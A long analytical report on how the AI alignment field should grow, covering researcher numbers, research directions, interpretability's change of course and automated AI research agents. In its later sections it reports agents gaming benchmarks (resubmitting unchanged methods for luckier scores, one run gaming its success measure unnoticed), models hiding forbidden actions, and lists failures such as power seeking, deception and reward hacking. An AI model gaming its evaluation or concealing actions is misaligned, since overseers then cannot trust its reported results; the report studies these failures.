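A λ below 1 may mean that people duplicate each other's work, that later recruits are weaker, or that everyone crowds into the same directions. λ is hard to measure, so economists often assume a value. Bloom and colleagues found that Moore's Law now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but this doesn't determine λ. If λ were 0.5, 18 times as many researchers would have made progress about 4.2 times as fast had the work stayed equally hard. Progress kept the same pace, so each step must have become about 4.2 times as hard. If λ were 1, each step must have become 18 times as hard. Crowding could explain the whole fall in output per researcher only if λ were zero, and few people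 would accept that 18 times as many researchers achieve nothing extra. We therefore can't infer much from the fall about what would happen if a field doubled this year.

Chu and Evans's figures allow a rough estimate of λ. Highly disruptive papers, meaning those in the top 5 per cent of all papers on the index, made up 8.8 per cent of papers in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6 per cent at 10,000 and 0.6 per cent at 100,000. This gives 88, 360 and 600 highly disruptive papers a year. The number rose roughly fourfold with the first tenfold increase in size, which implies a λ of 0.6, and 1.7-fold with the second, which implies 0.2. Counting every paper with a score above zero gives a λ of about 0.7 for both increases.

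These estimates use papers as a stand-in for researchers. They are probably too low, because the index gives lower scores to papers with long reference lists, which are common in large, recent fields. Local conditions also matter, such as the shortage of posts for the Soviet mathematicians. No single λ is likely to hold for every field, or even for one field as it grows. But in every version of the estimate, larger fields produced a greater total number of disruptive papers.

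### Is alignment research large enough to worry?

Alignment research is a small field by Chu and Evans's measure. The 744 safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences in 2025 put it near the bottom of their range, where the list of top papers still changes a lot and half of papers score as disruptive. Including preprints and blog posts would raise the count, but probably not to the sizes at which the effects become severe. If the number of conference papers kept doubling every year, as it did between 2024 and 2025, it would pass 10,000 in about four years.

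Alignment researchers could also pick up the habits of the larger field of machine learning. Artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, and many people who write safety papers read and cite other machine learning work and seek the approval of the researchers who produce it. A reviewer with a pile of conference submissions is overloaded even if few of them concern safety.

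A field can crowd around one person's ideas at any size. In the study of scientists' deaths, the median subfield contained only about 58 papers, yet a single eminent figure was enough to keep outsiders away. For a field of several hundred people, that is a more likely danger than the flood of papers that Chu and Evans describe. (Whether alignment's own researchers already crowd together is a separate question.)

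The opposite worry is that a small field has too few people to find good directions. If each researcher independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding an important new direction in a given year, a field of 600 has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one that year, and a field of 1,200 has a 70 per cent chance. The smaller field could go several years without finding one, and growth would help a great deal. Low turnover isn't always a bad sign. Chu and Evans acknowledge that a new field may try many approaches until it settles on a fruitful one, which then supports its growth.

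The calculation assumes that the researchers search independently. If the 600 researchers learned from the same few mentors and think alike in groups of ten, they have only 60 separate chances, and the probability of finding anything falls to 6 per cent. Recruits who bring different ideas would then add far more than the same number of recruits who think alike. A hundred outsiders who all think differently would find 0.03 new directions a year on average, even if changing fields made each of them only a third as likely to succeed, compared with 0.01 for a hundred people who think alike in groups of ten.

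## Does alignment research lack good directions?

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that alignment can have plenty of researchers and still make little progress, because most of them look in the wrong places. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. If the comparison is fair, D is very low, and more researchers or mentors would mostly add to the work being done in the wrong places.

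### How researchers end up on easy problems

Wentworth's post assumes that most researchers are searching in the wrong place and tries to explain how this came about. It links to other essays for arguments against particular directions.

The main explanation is a story about two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue to help a person judge an answer. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether his work makes AI safer, but anyone can see that he has results.

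This effect could be strong. If 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year half of those on the hard problem give up but only a tenth of those on the easy one do, then after three years about 13 people are left on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one. The hard problem's share has fallen from 50 per cent to 15. This would happen even if nobody were lazy or dishonest, and regardless of which problem mattered more. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

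The post describes two other pressures. A company racing to build powerful AI also needs a safety strategy, so it will tend to favour experts whose view of the risks allows it to keep racing. And when researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to start, they go back to something easier and justify it afterwards. They may say that the easier version is still useful, or that their methods only have to work on near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.

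Wentworth also blames recruitment. In his view, most newcomers have come through effective altruism clubs at universities, whose members are mainly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lack the skill to see how to approach the hardest problems. Recruiting more of them would give the field more Bobs. But in the calculation above, doubling both groups would double the number of people working on the hard problem and leave its share at 15 per cent. Recruitment makes things worse only if the majority influences everyone else, for example by deciding who gets grants and which results count as progress. That may be why Wentworth wants people who work on the hard problems to form a community mostly separate from the present field.

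Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. The degree itself doesn't matter (he has only a first degree), but he thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, gives less general technical skill. He has tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. His main evidence is ILIAD, an alignment theory conference where most participants seemed to see ways of attacking the hard problems. This is weak evidence, because people who saw no way to attack them would have had less reason to attend. Physicists would also be moving to an unfamiliar subject, so the pivot penalty may apply to them.

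### What other researchers replied

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, shared some of these concerns but thought it silly to dismiss nearly the whole field. He defended debate and also sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. He thought that alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influence policy much more than long conceptual essays. He considered mathematical theory neglected and perhaps crucial, but admitted that it might arrive too late or fail while mainstream methods succeeded. Even a successful theory would need mainstream experiments to build on.

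Another researcher replied that mainstream work is valuable, but that so many people now do it that one more person would add much less there than in theoretical work. This could be true even if Wentworth has misjudged everyone's motives, but it would be hard to test because theoretical work has few results to compare.

Later reviews of the post were divided. A hostile reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. The reviewer also repeated researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. A more favourable reviewer found the account of recruitment and flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly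 at the central problem.

Some of the disagreement is about how long progress takes. One commenter, who is at least as pessimistic as Wentworth, thought the field as it was in 2024 would solve the real problems by working on whatever it could, but only after a very long time. Another pointed out that newcomers are useless at first but some improve. Easy projects are partly training, so what people work on after five years is better evidence about the field than what they choose in their first summer.

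### Missing concepts

In his retrospective *What just happened?*, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo gives a different explanation for the lack of good directions. He argues that science advances when people develop new concepts, which eventually link up into a new way of describing the whole subject. He calls such a set of concepts an ontology, and thinks the field's biggest mistake was failing to see that progress works this way. Early alignment researchers reasoned about agents and the goals they would pursue, while machine learning researchers think more about training, data and measured performance. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) considers the hard push by Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, for engagement with the machine learning ontology a significant mistake.

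Ngo blames early alignment researchers as well as machine learning. He thinks they treated informal, abstract arguments as far more decisive than they were, and spent a lot of effort persuading sceptics when they should have been developing their own ideas.

If Ngo is right, moving people from one existing direction to another won't raise D much, because the best directions require concepts nobody has yet. But one reader objected that new concepts rarely displace old ones until experimental evidence supports them, as the Michelson–Morley experiment supported relativity over Newtonian physics. Alignment theorists made their arguments long before there were AI systems to test them on, and much of the evidence, such as models that cheat to earn a reward, is only a few years old. On that account, the field's early concepts may have failed to spread because nobody could test them.

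In a sequel, *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers also played a major part in making AI more capable, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. This would change the opening formula, which assumes that poorly chosen research neither helps nor harms. In the example, 20 per cent of the work was useful and output was 60. If another 10 per cent were as harmful as the useful work was helpful, net output would be 30. If the harmful share were larger than the useful one, each new mentor would do net harm. Few people in the field would claim that it is, and the same piece of work can both help and harm, because a model that follows instructions better is safer in some ways and also more useful to its developer.

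### What the field works on

Fellowship projects are one way to see which directions attract newcomers. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) labels the projects and mentors' streams published by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. Garg sees each project as a bet on where the next researchers should train. Such lists probably lean towards problems that people can make progress on in a few months, because a fellow who finishes with nothing to show will struggle to get a job. A mentor may therefore work on a hard problem but offer fellows an easier one.

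Estimates of full-time staff avoid this problem, though they are rough. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is one of the larger directions. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (FTEs) are trying to reconstruct what networks compute. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists another 30 to 60 in "pragmatic" interpretability, which looks for practical uses without requiring a full explanation. Together, these groups would make up between a fifth and two-fifths of McAleese's 604. The true share is probably lower, since the review includes university researchers whom McAleese may have missed, and a few names appear in both groups.

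### Interpretability reconsidered

Wentworth argues that researchers will stay with a direction that keeps producing visible results, whether or not it makes AI safer. Mechanistic interpretability is a good test of this claim because it produced plenty of results and its leaders have since changed course.

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda. Nanda, one of the field's founders, now thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead, because he sees no way to reach a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped focusing on ambitious reverse engineering. The team would instead choose problems that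 bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measure its progress on test tasks. It urged other researchers with the same goals to do the same.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gave more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used tools that do this in its monitoring.

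The need for interpretability had also changed, because new models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and developers can rely less on reading it. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". A direction's value therefore depends partly on what the newest models do, so even a perfect estimate of D would soon be out of date. Better monitoring, for example, is worth more now than when models wrote down most of their reasoning.

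These changes are some evidence against Wentworth. His selection story doesn't explain why researchers with good careers and plenty of results would conclude that their original aim was out of reach, as two leading teams did. But both teams moved towards work that produces results sooner, as we would expect from his argument. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if a better score becomes the only visible form of progress, nobody will ask separately whether researchers have learned anything about the model. Methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than simpler methods but must compete with them, so the research that survives may be whatever scores well. The post's example is a tool that explains internal activity in words. Its makers admit that the tool is itself a black box, and that nobody can tell which part of the activity produced a given explanation.

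### Was the ambitious version a mistake?

In May 2026, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out. He wished the typical safety researcher were much more ambitious, and complained that jobs and funding favour less ambitious work (Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*).

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, disagreed about interpretability. He thought it had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because its researchers could have been doing something else. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished researchers had either turned to practical problems sooner or been more careful in their claims about progress. He did not object to ambition itself, and thought the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical group, had been a good bet when it began.

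The loss that Shlegeris describes depends on what interpretability researchers would have done otherwise. The field lost other safety work if they would have done that instead, but it lost much less if interpretability drew them into AI safety from ordinary machine-learning jobs. The supervisors' time is harder to justify, because most supervisors would probably have been in the field anyway and could have trained people in another direction.

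Braun later separated two groups that the original post had combined. The first gives up high pay and outside recognition to do research they think valuable, whether ambitious or incremental. The second tries to solve fundamental problems whose solutions could greatly improve our ability to control AI. Braun expected little disagreement about the first group, but guessed that he and Shlegeris differed on how far the value of ambitious work exceeds that of incremental work.

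That difference can be large even if both agree about the chances of success. If an ambitious project has a 2 per cent chance of producing 1,000 units of value, it is worth 20 on average, twice as much as an incremental project that reliably produces 10. If success would produce only 300 units, the ambitious project is worth 6 and the incremental one is better. In both cases 49 out of 50 such projects fail, so nobody can tell from the failures who was right.

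### More problems than people

Many people think alignment has more worthwhile problems than people to solve them. Published agendas such as the *Singapore Consensus* support this view, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds alignment research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists problems in that direction alone, with contributors from at least a dozen companies, nonprofits and universities.

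*How hard a problem is alignment?* treats the remaining work as a number of person-years. It argues that AI safety looks harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. If every person-year counts equally, four to nine times as much work remains as has been done. If the field has always grown by 21 per cent a year, McAleese's estimate, and continues to do so, it would finish in about 8 to 12 years. Growth of 42 per cent a year from now on would shorten that to 6 to 8 years.

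However, any estimate of how much of the work is done depends on a judgement about D. Someone who agrees with Wentworth would say that most of the person-years so far brought the solution no closer, and would doubt that more of the same work would solve the problem, since the hard part is finding a way to start.

The field can also produce a long list of problems without agreeing on which ones matter. Chughtai, Nanda and Arthur Conmy helped write the interpretability list, and by the end of that year all three had signed the Google DeepMind team's announcement. Lindsey also contributed to the list. Within two years their teams had different priorities, though the four may still have thought the problems were well chosen.

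People who can start a new direction may be even scarcer. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that developers might build human-level AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, that nobody would know how to align it, and that researchers should therefore work on this case. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) credits the post, along with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with founding what is now more or less the standard approach. A few people's choice of problem can therefore determine what a field works on for a decade. Other researchers could join because the post gave them a problem they could study with ordinary machine learning.

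The field may drive such people away before they succeed. Alice, in Wentworth's story, understood her problem better than when she started, but she had nothing to show a funder. Braun thinks ambitious proposals are very hard to judge because they rarely have good short-term milestones and often come from people without an obvious track record. He guesses that Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. Employers told MATS that they still want iterators most, so a connector, who could open up a new direction, may struggle to find anyone to pay for the search.

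According to Braun, the best interpretability researchers could advise grantmakers on proposals far more often than grantmakers ask them to. He expects the same is true of other research directions. More advice would make it easier to fund unusual projects, though advisers who have spent years on one direction may judge competing ones poorly.

### Why nobody can put a number on D

In the comments on Wentworth's post, one researcher thought that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the central problem, and praised Redwood Research, METR and ARC. Another guessed that more than 90 per cent of the money goes to people who don't seriously claim that their research would plausibly help with the central problem. The first figure is a share of one person's acquaintances and the second is a share of funding, but as rough estimates of D they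 suggest about 0.9 and less than 0.1 respectively.

A gap that wide changes what a funder should do. The table returns to the opening example, in which 100 mentors supervise 300 newcomers.

| | If D is 0.1 | If D is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful output now | 30 | 270 |
| Gain from 50 more mentors | 15 | 135 |
| Gain from moving a tenth of the work to directions that matter | 30 | 30 |

If D is 0.1, moving the work gains twice as much as hiring the mentors, but if D is 0.9, hiring the mentors gains four and a half times as much as moving the work. So people may disagree about whether alignment lacks mentors simply because they disagree about the research, even if they agree on everything else about mentors.

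Averaging the experts' answers wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose half the field works on interpretability and half on theory. One expert believes that only the interpretability work matters, and another believes that only the theory does. Both will say that D is 0.5, so they appear to agree. But if a tenth of the field moves from interpretability to theory, the first expert's estimate of D falls to 0.4 and the second's rises to 0.6.

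The answer depends largely on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. He uses a graph by Chris Olah, his colleague at Anthropic, that spreads probability over many levels of difficulty. Suppose an expert gives equal odds to an easy world, in which 80 per cent of current work is useful, and a hard one, in which 5 per cent is. The expert's average for D is about 0.43, which is wrong in both worlds. In the easy world the field might succeed without much extra help, so a funder may care more about the 5 per cent figure.

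Christiano, who now heads ARC, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Several approaches together could still have a good chance. If five each had a 30 per cent chance of working and would fail for unrelated reasons, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one worked. But if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, they would all fail, and a sixth approach without that assumption could be worth more than any improvement to the other five.

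## Does AI that does research change what is scarce?

Some alignment researchers think the field has plenty of good directions and too few people to pursue them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe their own work at Anthropic this way in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, so they built AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. After 800 hours of combined work, they scored 0.97, where 1 means the strong model does as well as one trained on correct answers. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

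If agents like these can do a newcomer's work, recruitment no longer limits R in the opening formula. Whether they can do that work depends on the kind of research.

### Ten failures with ready-made tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave similar agents ten tasks. Each task was to train a small, openly available model out of one kind of bad behaviour.

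| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
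| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

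The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU) and posted the score for the others to read. The rules banned copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on test questions, and a separate AI monitor read the code to enforce them.

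Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

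For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

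All of this depended on people having already defined the failures and built the tests. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. If nobody has yet learned to measure a failure, the agents would have no score to optimise, and such failures may include some of the most dangerous ones in future models.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers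 closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either didn't help or damaged the model's other abilities, and a researcher might have fixed that after one trial run.

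The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each researcher earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The comparison leaves out the work of building the benchmarks and the GPU time, which would be about 75 hours for 150 attempts.

In another comparison, 30 runs started from one of the human ideas and 30 chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start. But every run began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, and the agents stayed close to what they found there. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one approach from the literature. Cheap agents could therefore increase the amount of research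 in a field without adding to its variety.

### Can AI judge research proposals?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked that researcher's favourite 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. The weakest model scored about 41 per cent.

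These scores are very uncertain. A model that guessed would score 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points

About 95 per cent of models that guessed would score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 scored barely outside the range expected from guessing. The true range is wider, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would reach 60 per cent. The other 18 models all scored within the range, so there is no good evidence that even the weakest does worse than guessing.

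But Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, and it got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It got only about four right of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions to give this little weight. Developers may be able to correct such a specific bias.

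The human figure of 77 per cent is also less impressive than it looks. It applies only to the clear cases left after filtering, and before discussion the researchers agreed with one another on 53 per cent of pairs, hardly better than chance. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Another objected that the researchers could talk to each other while the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

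Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model could also agree with the experts and be wrong. If most safety researchers are pursuing the wrong directions, as Wentworth believes, a model could get a high score by making the same mistake.

### Designing experiments and choosing problems

Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, with a separate AI agent writing the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best experts' results with less than half the compute, though the margin of error ranges from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. A model's run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

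Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. But when Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared AI proposals with what researchers published the following year, the models matched the researchers in broad direction and fell far behind on concrete approaches. A proposal that nobody pursued may still have been good, so this comparison also measures agreement with a community rather than success.

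### What cheap experiments do to the other inputs

In the opening example, 300 supervised newcomers produced 60 units of useful output at a D of 0.2, and raising D to 0.3 added 30. If agents let the field run 3,000 equally good projects, the same increase would add 300 units. A newcomer who only carries out other people's experiments would add very little, because another agent could do that work for a few dollars an hour. Employers told MATS that they expected to need more connectors as AI took over routine experiments.

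Newcomers could still do other work. frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people have to decide which measures are worth improving, and that automation could free them to design new ones and interpret surprising results. People who build sound tests for failures that nobody yet measures would become more valuable, because agents could start working on those failures the same day.

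Results also need checking. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company would then believe it had aligned a model when it hadn't, which is more dangerous than knowing it had failed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score. People who know the subject well can also miss cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run at Arcadia Impact in which an agent spent some of its time gaming the measure of success. The researcher in charge missed this, and the team discovered it only when they analysed the logs.

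Checking the agents' research could soon take longer than the research itself. If a person needs two hours to check each method, the agents' two-day output of 150 methods would take 300 hours to check, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. A trustworthy score would let the person check only the top few. Otherwise, somebody experienced has to read far more of the work, and those who can do that are largely the same people who mentor newcomers.

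Organisations that replace beginners with agents save money now, but beginners have usually learned to judge research by doing it. If too few of them get the chance, the field will later have fewer people who can check the agents' work.

### Computing power as a fourth input

Chen and colleagues needed little computing power because each trial took half an hour on one GPU. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each trial took two days on eight GPUs, 150 trials would use 57,600 GPU-hours instead of 75. Computing power could then limit the number of experiments, even with plenty of researchers or agents.

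Safety research competes for computing power with an AI company's other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one company that divides its computing power between research to make AI more capable, safety research and customers. In the starting case, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Total computing power doubles every six months, and the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Capability research has diminishing returns, so halving its share delays the end of this period by only about four months.

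Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. It progresses at a speed of:

½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

The first half is learning that needs no computing power of its own, such as studying models already in use. The second half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning overall by about a fifth.

Taking the extra computing power from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research delays better models but gives safety knowledge more time to build up before they arrive. Gan finds that the better source depends on whether customers could use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months. If they could, delay would lose a lot of value, and the extra computing power should come from customers. If they couldn't, some should come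 from capability research too.

In Gan's main case, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period, enough to raise the safety share to nearly 15 per cent throughout. If the company does more of the safety work early, the chance that humans lose control of AI falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent, which assumes that such research works well. In the main case, safety knowledge never goes out of date, and the danger ends after the 18 months. In the model, a regulator can tell safety research from capability research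 and enforce the split, and rival companies appear only as a deadline.

The model also includes no researchers. Computing power turns into safety knowledge without anyone choosing the problem or checking the answer, so the model can't show whether a company has a greater shortage of computing power or mentors. It shows how much computing power could matter if agents did nearly all the work. According to Gan, Anthropic reported that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of 2026. Donors can pay for computing power at a nonprofit or university, but only Anthropic can change the share of its own research computing that goes to safety.

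### Could AI replace some of the mentoring?

AI could also make newcomers more useful by reducing the supervision they need. A research lead with ten hours a week can supervise two beginners who each need five. If an AI assistant helped beginners plan experiments and find mistakes, and each then needed only two hours, the same lead could supervise five, which would ease the shortage of mentors without anyone having to train new ones.

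Sherburn's results make this plausible, since a model that designs experiments better than experts should be able to advise a beginner. But Sherburn tested models working with a coding agent and did not test beginners using models. A beginner has to notice when the advice is wrong, and the researcher at Arcadia Impact missed a problem despite knowing the task well. Beginners with agents would also produce more results for someone to check, which could take up the time the mentor saved.

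An AI tutor could probably teach techniques and explain papers, which would free up mentors' time. It would be worse at teaching research taste, which the best mentors may pass on, because models seem weakest at choosing problems. It also can't give the personal recommendations that employers rely on.

None of these experiments gave beginners an AI tutor, so they don't show how many hours of mentoring such a tutor would save. A fellowship could find out by randomly choosing half of its fellows to receive AI tools but only half the usual mentoring time, then asking reviewers to compare the two groups' research without knowing which fellows were in which group.

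## Should the field expand quickly or concentrate its effort?

AI tools might let each mentor supervise more beginners, but how fast the field should grow would still be an open question. Some people want to recruit as quickly as possible, while others would put the same money and mentoring into fewer people or projects.

### The case for growing fast

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* makes one of the fullest cases for expansion. AI safety grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, but the AI industry is growing even faster, in both money and staff. The best people are also considerably more productive than their peers, so recruiting one of them can do a great deal of good.

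Other evidence also supports expanding quickly. MATS can't reliably rank its stronger applicants, so a programme that admits very few will reject some of the best by chance. Recruiting people who think differently from one another makes it more likely that someone finds a good research direction. Training also takes time, so if the field waits until it urgently needs more researchers, they will arrive too late.

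80,000 Hours' main example is BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Its seven staff have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those people 10 per cent more likely to join the field, BlueDot has added nearly 100 careers since 2021. But the 10 per cent is an illustration, and if the true figure were 1 per cent, BlueDot would have added about ten. Those ten people would each have to stay for three and a half years to match the roughly 35 years of research that seven people could have done since 2021.

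BlueDot's count of 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with a field of just over a thousand people, because nearly all of them would need to have taken a BlueDot course. Either the field is much larger, or BlueDot counts jobs that a headcount would leave out.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) makes a similar argument from a funder's point of view. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds training, outreach and events, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Bergal argues that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. As evidence that such efforts succeed, Bergal cites a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that Bergal's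 team funded.

Bergal admits that the sample may be skewed. Some respondents came through the organisations being evaluated, and people may be more likely to name a funder's grantees when the funder is asking. The survey also mostly missed people who took a course and then did something else. Twenty-five per cent of respondents named university groups, the most common influence. Only 2 per cent named MATS, which was just starting in the period the answers mostly cover. The survey is therefore better evidence about student groups and careers advice than about fellowships, which need far more mentoring.

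Buck Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS and his own organisation, Redwood Research, represented two philosophies of how to get more safety research done. He was very unsure which was better, but thought MATS looked at least competitive.

### The case for holding back

The case for concentration rests on the risks of growing quickly. If mentors are scarce, each extra newcomer takes attention away from somebody else. Newcomers with little guidance tend to choose whatever is popular, because that is where they can find code, papers and jobs. As the share of experienced people falls, trivial or wrong results are more likely to go unchallenged, and standards drop. Some recruits end up making AI more capable. And if funding stops growing, many will be unable to find jobs in the field, as young biologists found after the NIH's funding boom.

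Few people hold all of these views. Wentworth holds some of them, since he would rather have a few people with a physicist's technical skill than more recruits from university clubs. Ryan Kidd took several of them seriously in 2023 in MATS's *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, which answered three criticisms: that fast growth produces more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, that it contributes to AI capabilities, and that it fills the field with naive or overly deferential people.

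Kidd replied that alumni create some jobs themselves, and that three had already started teams or organisations. One of these was Apollo Research, whose founder told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". This is a good answer for a small programme, but it is less convincing now that fellowships train a couple of thousand people a year, unless many more of them become founders.

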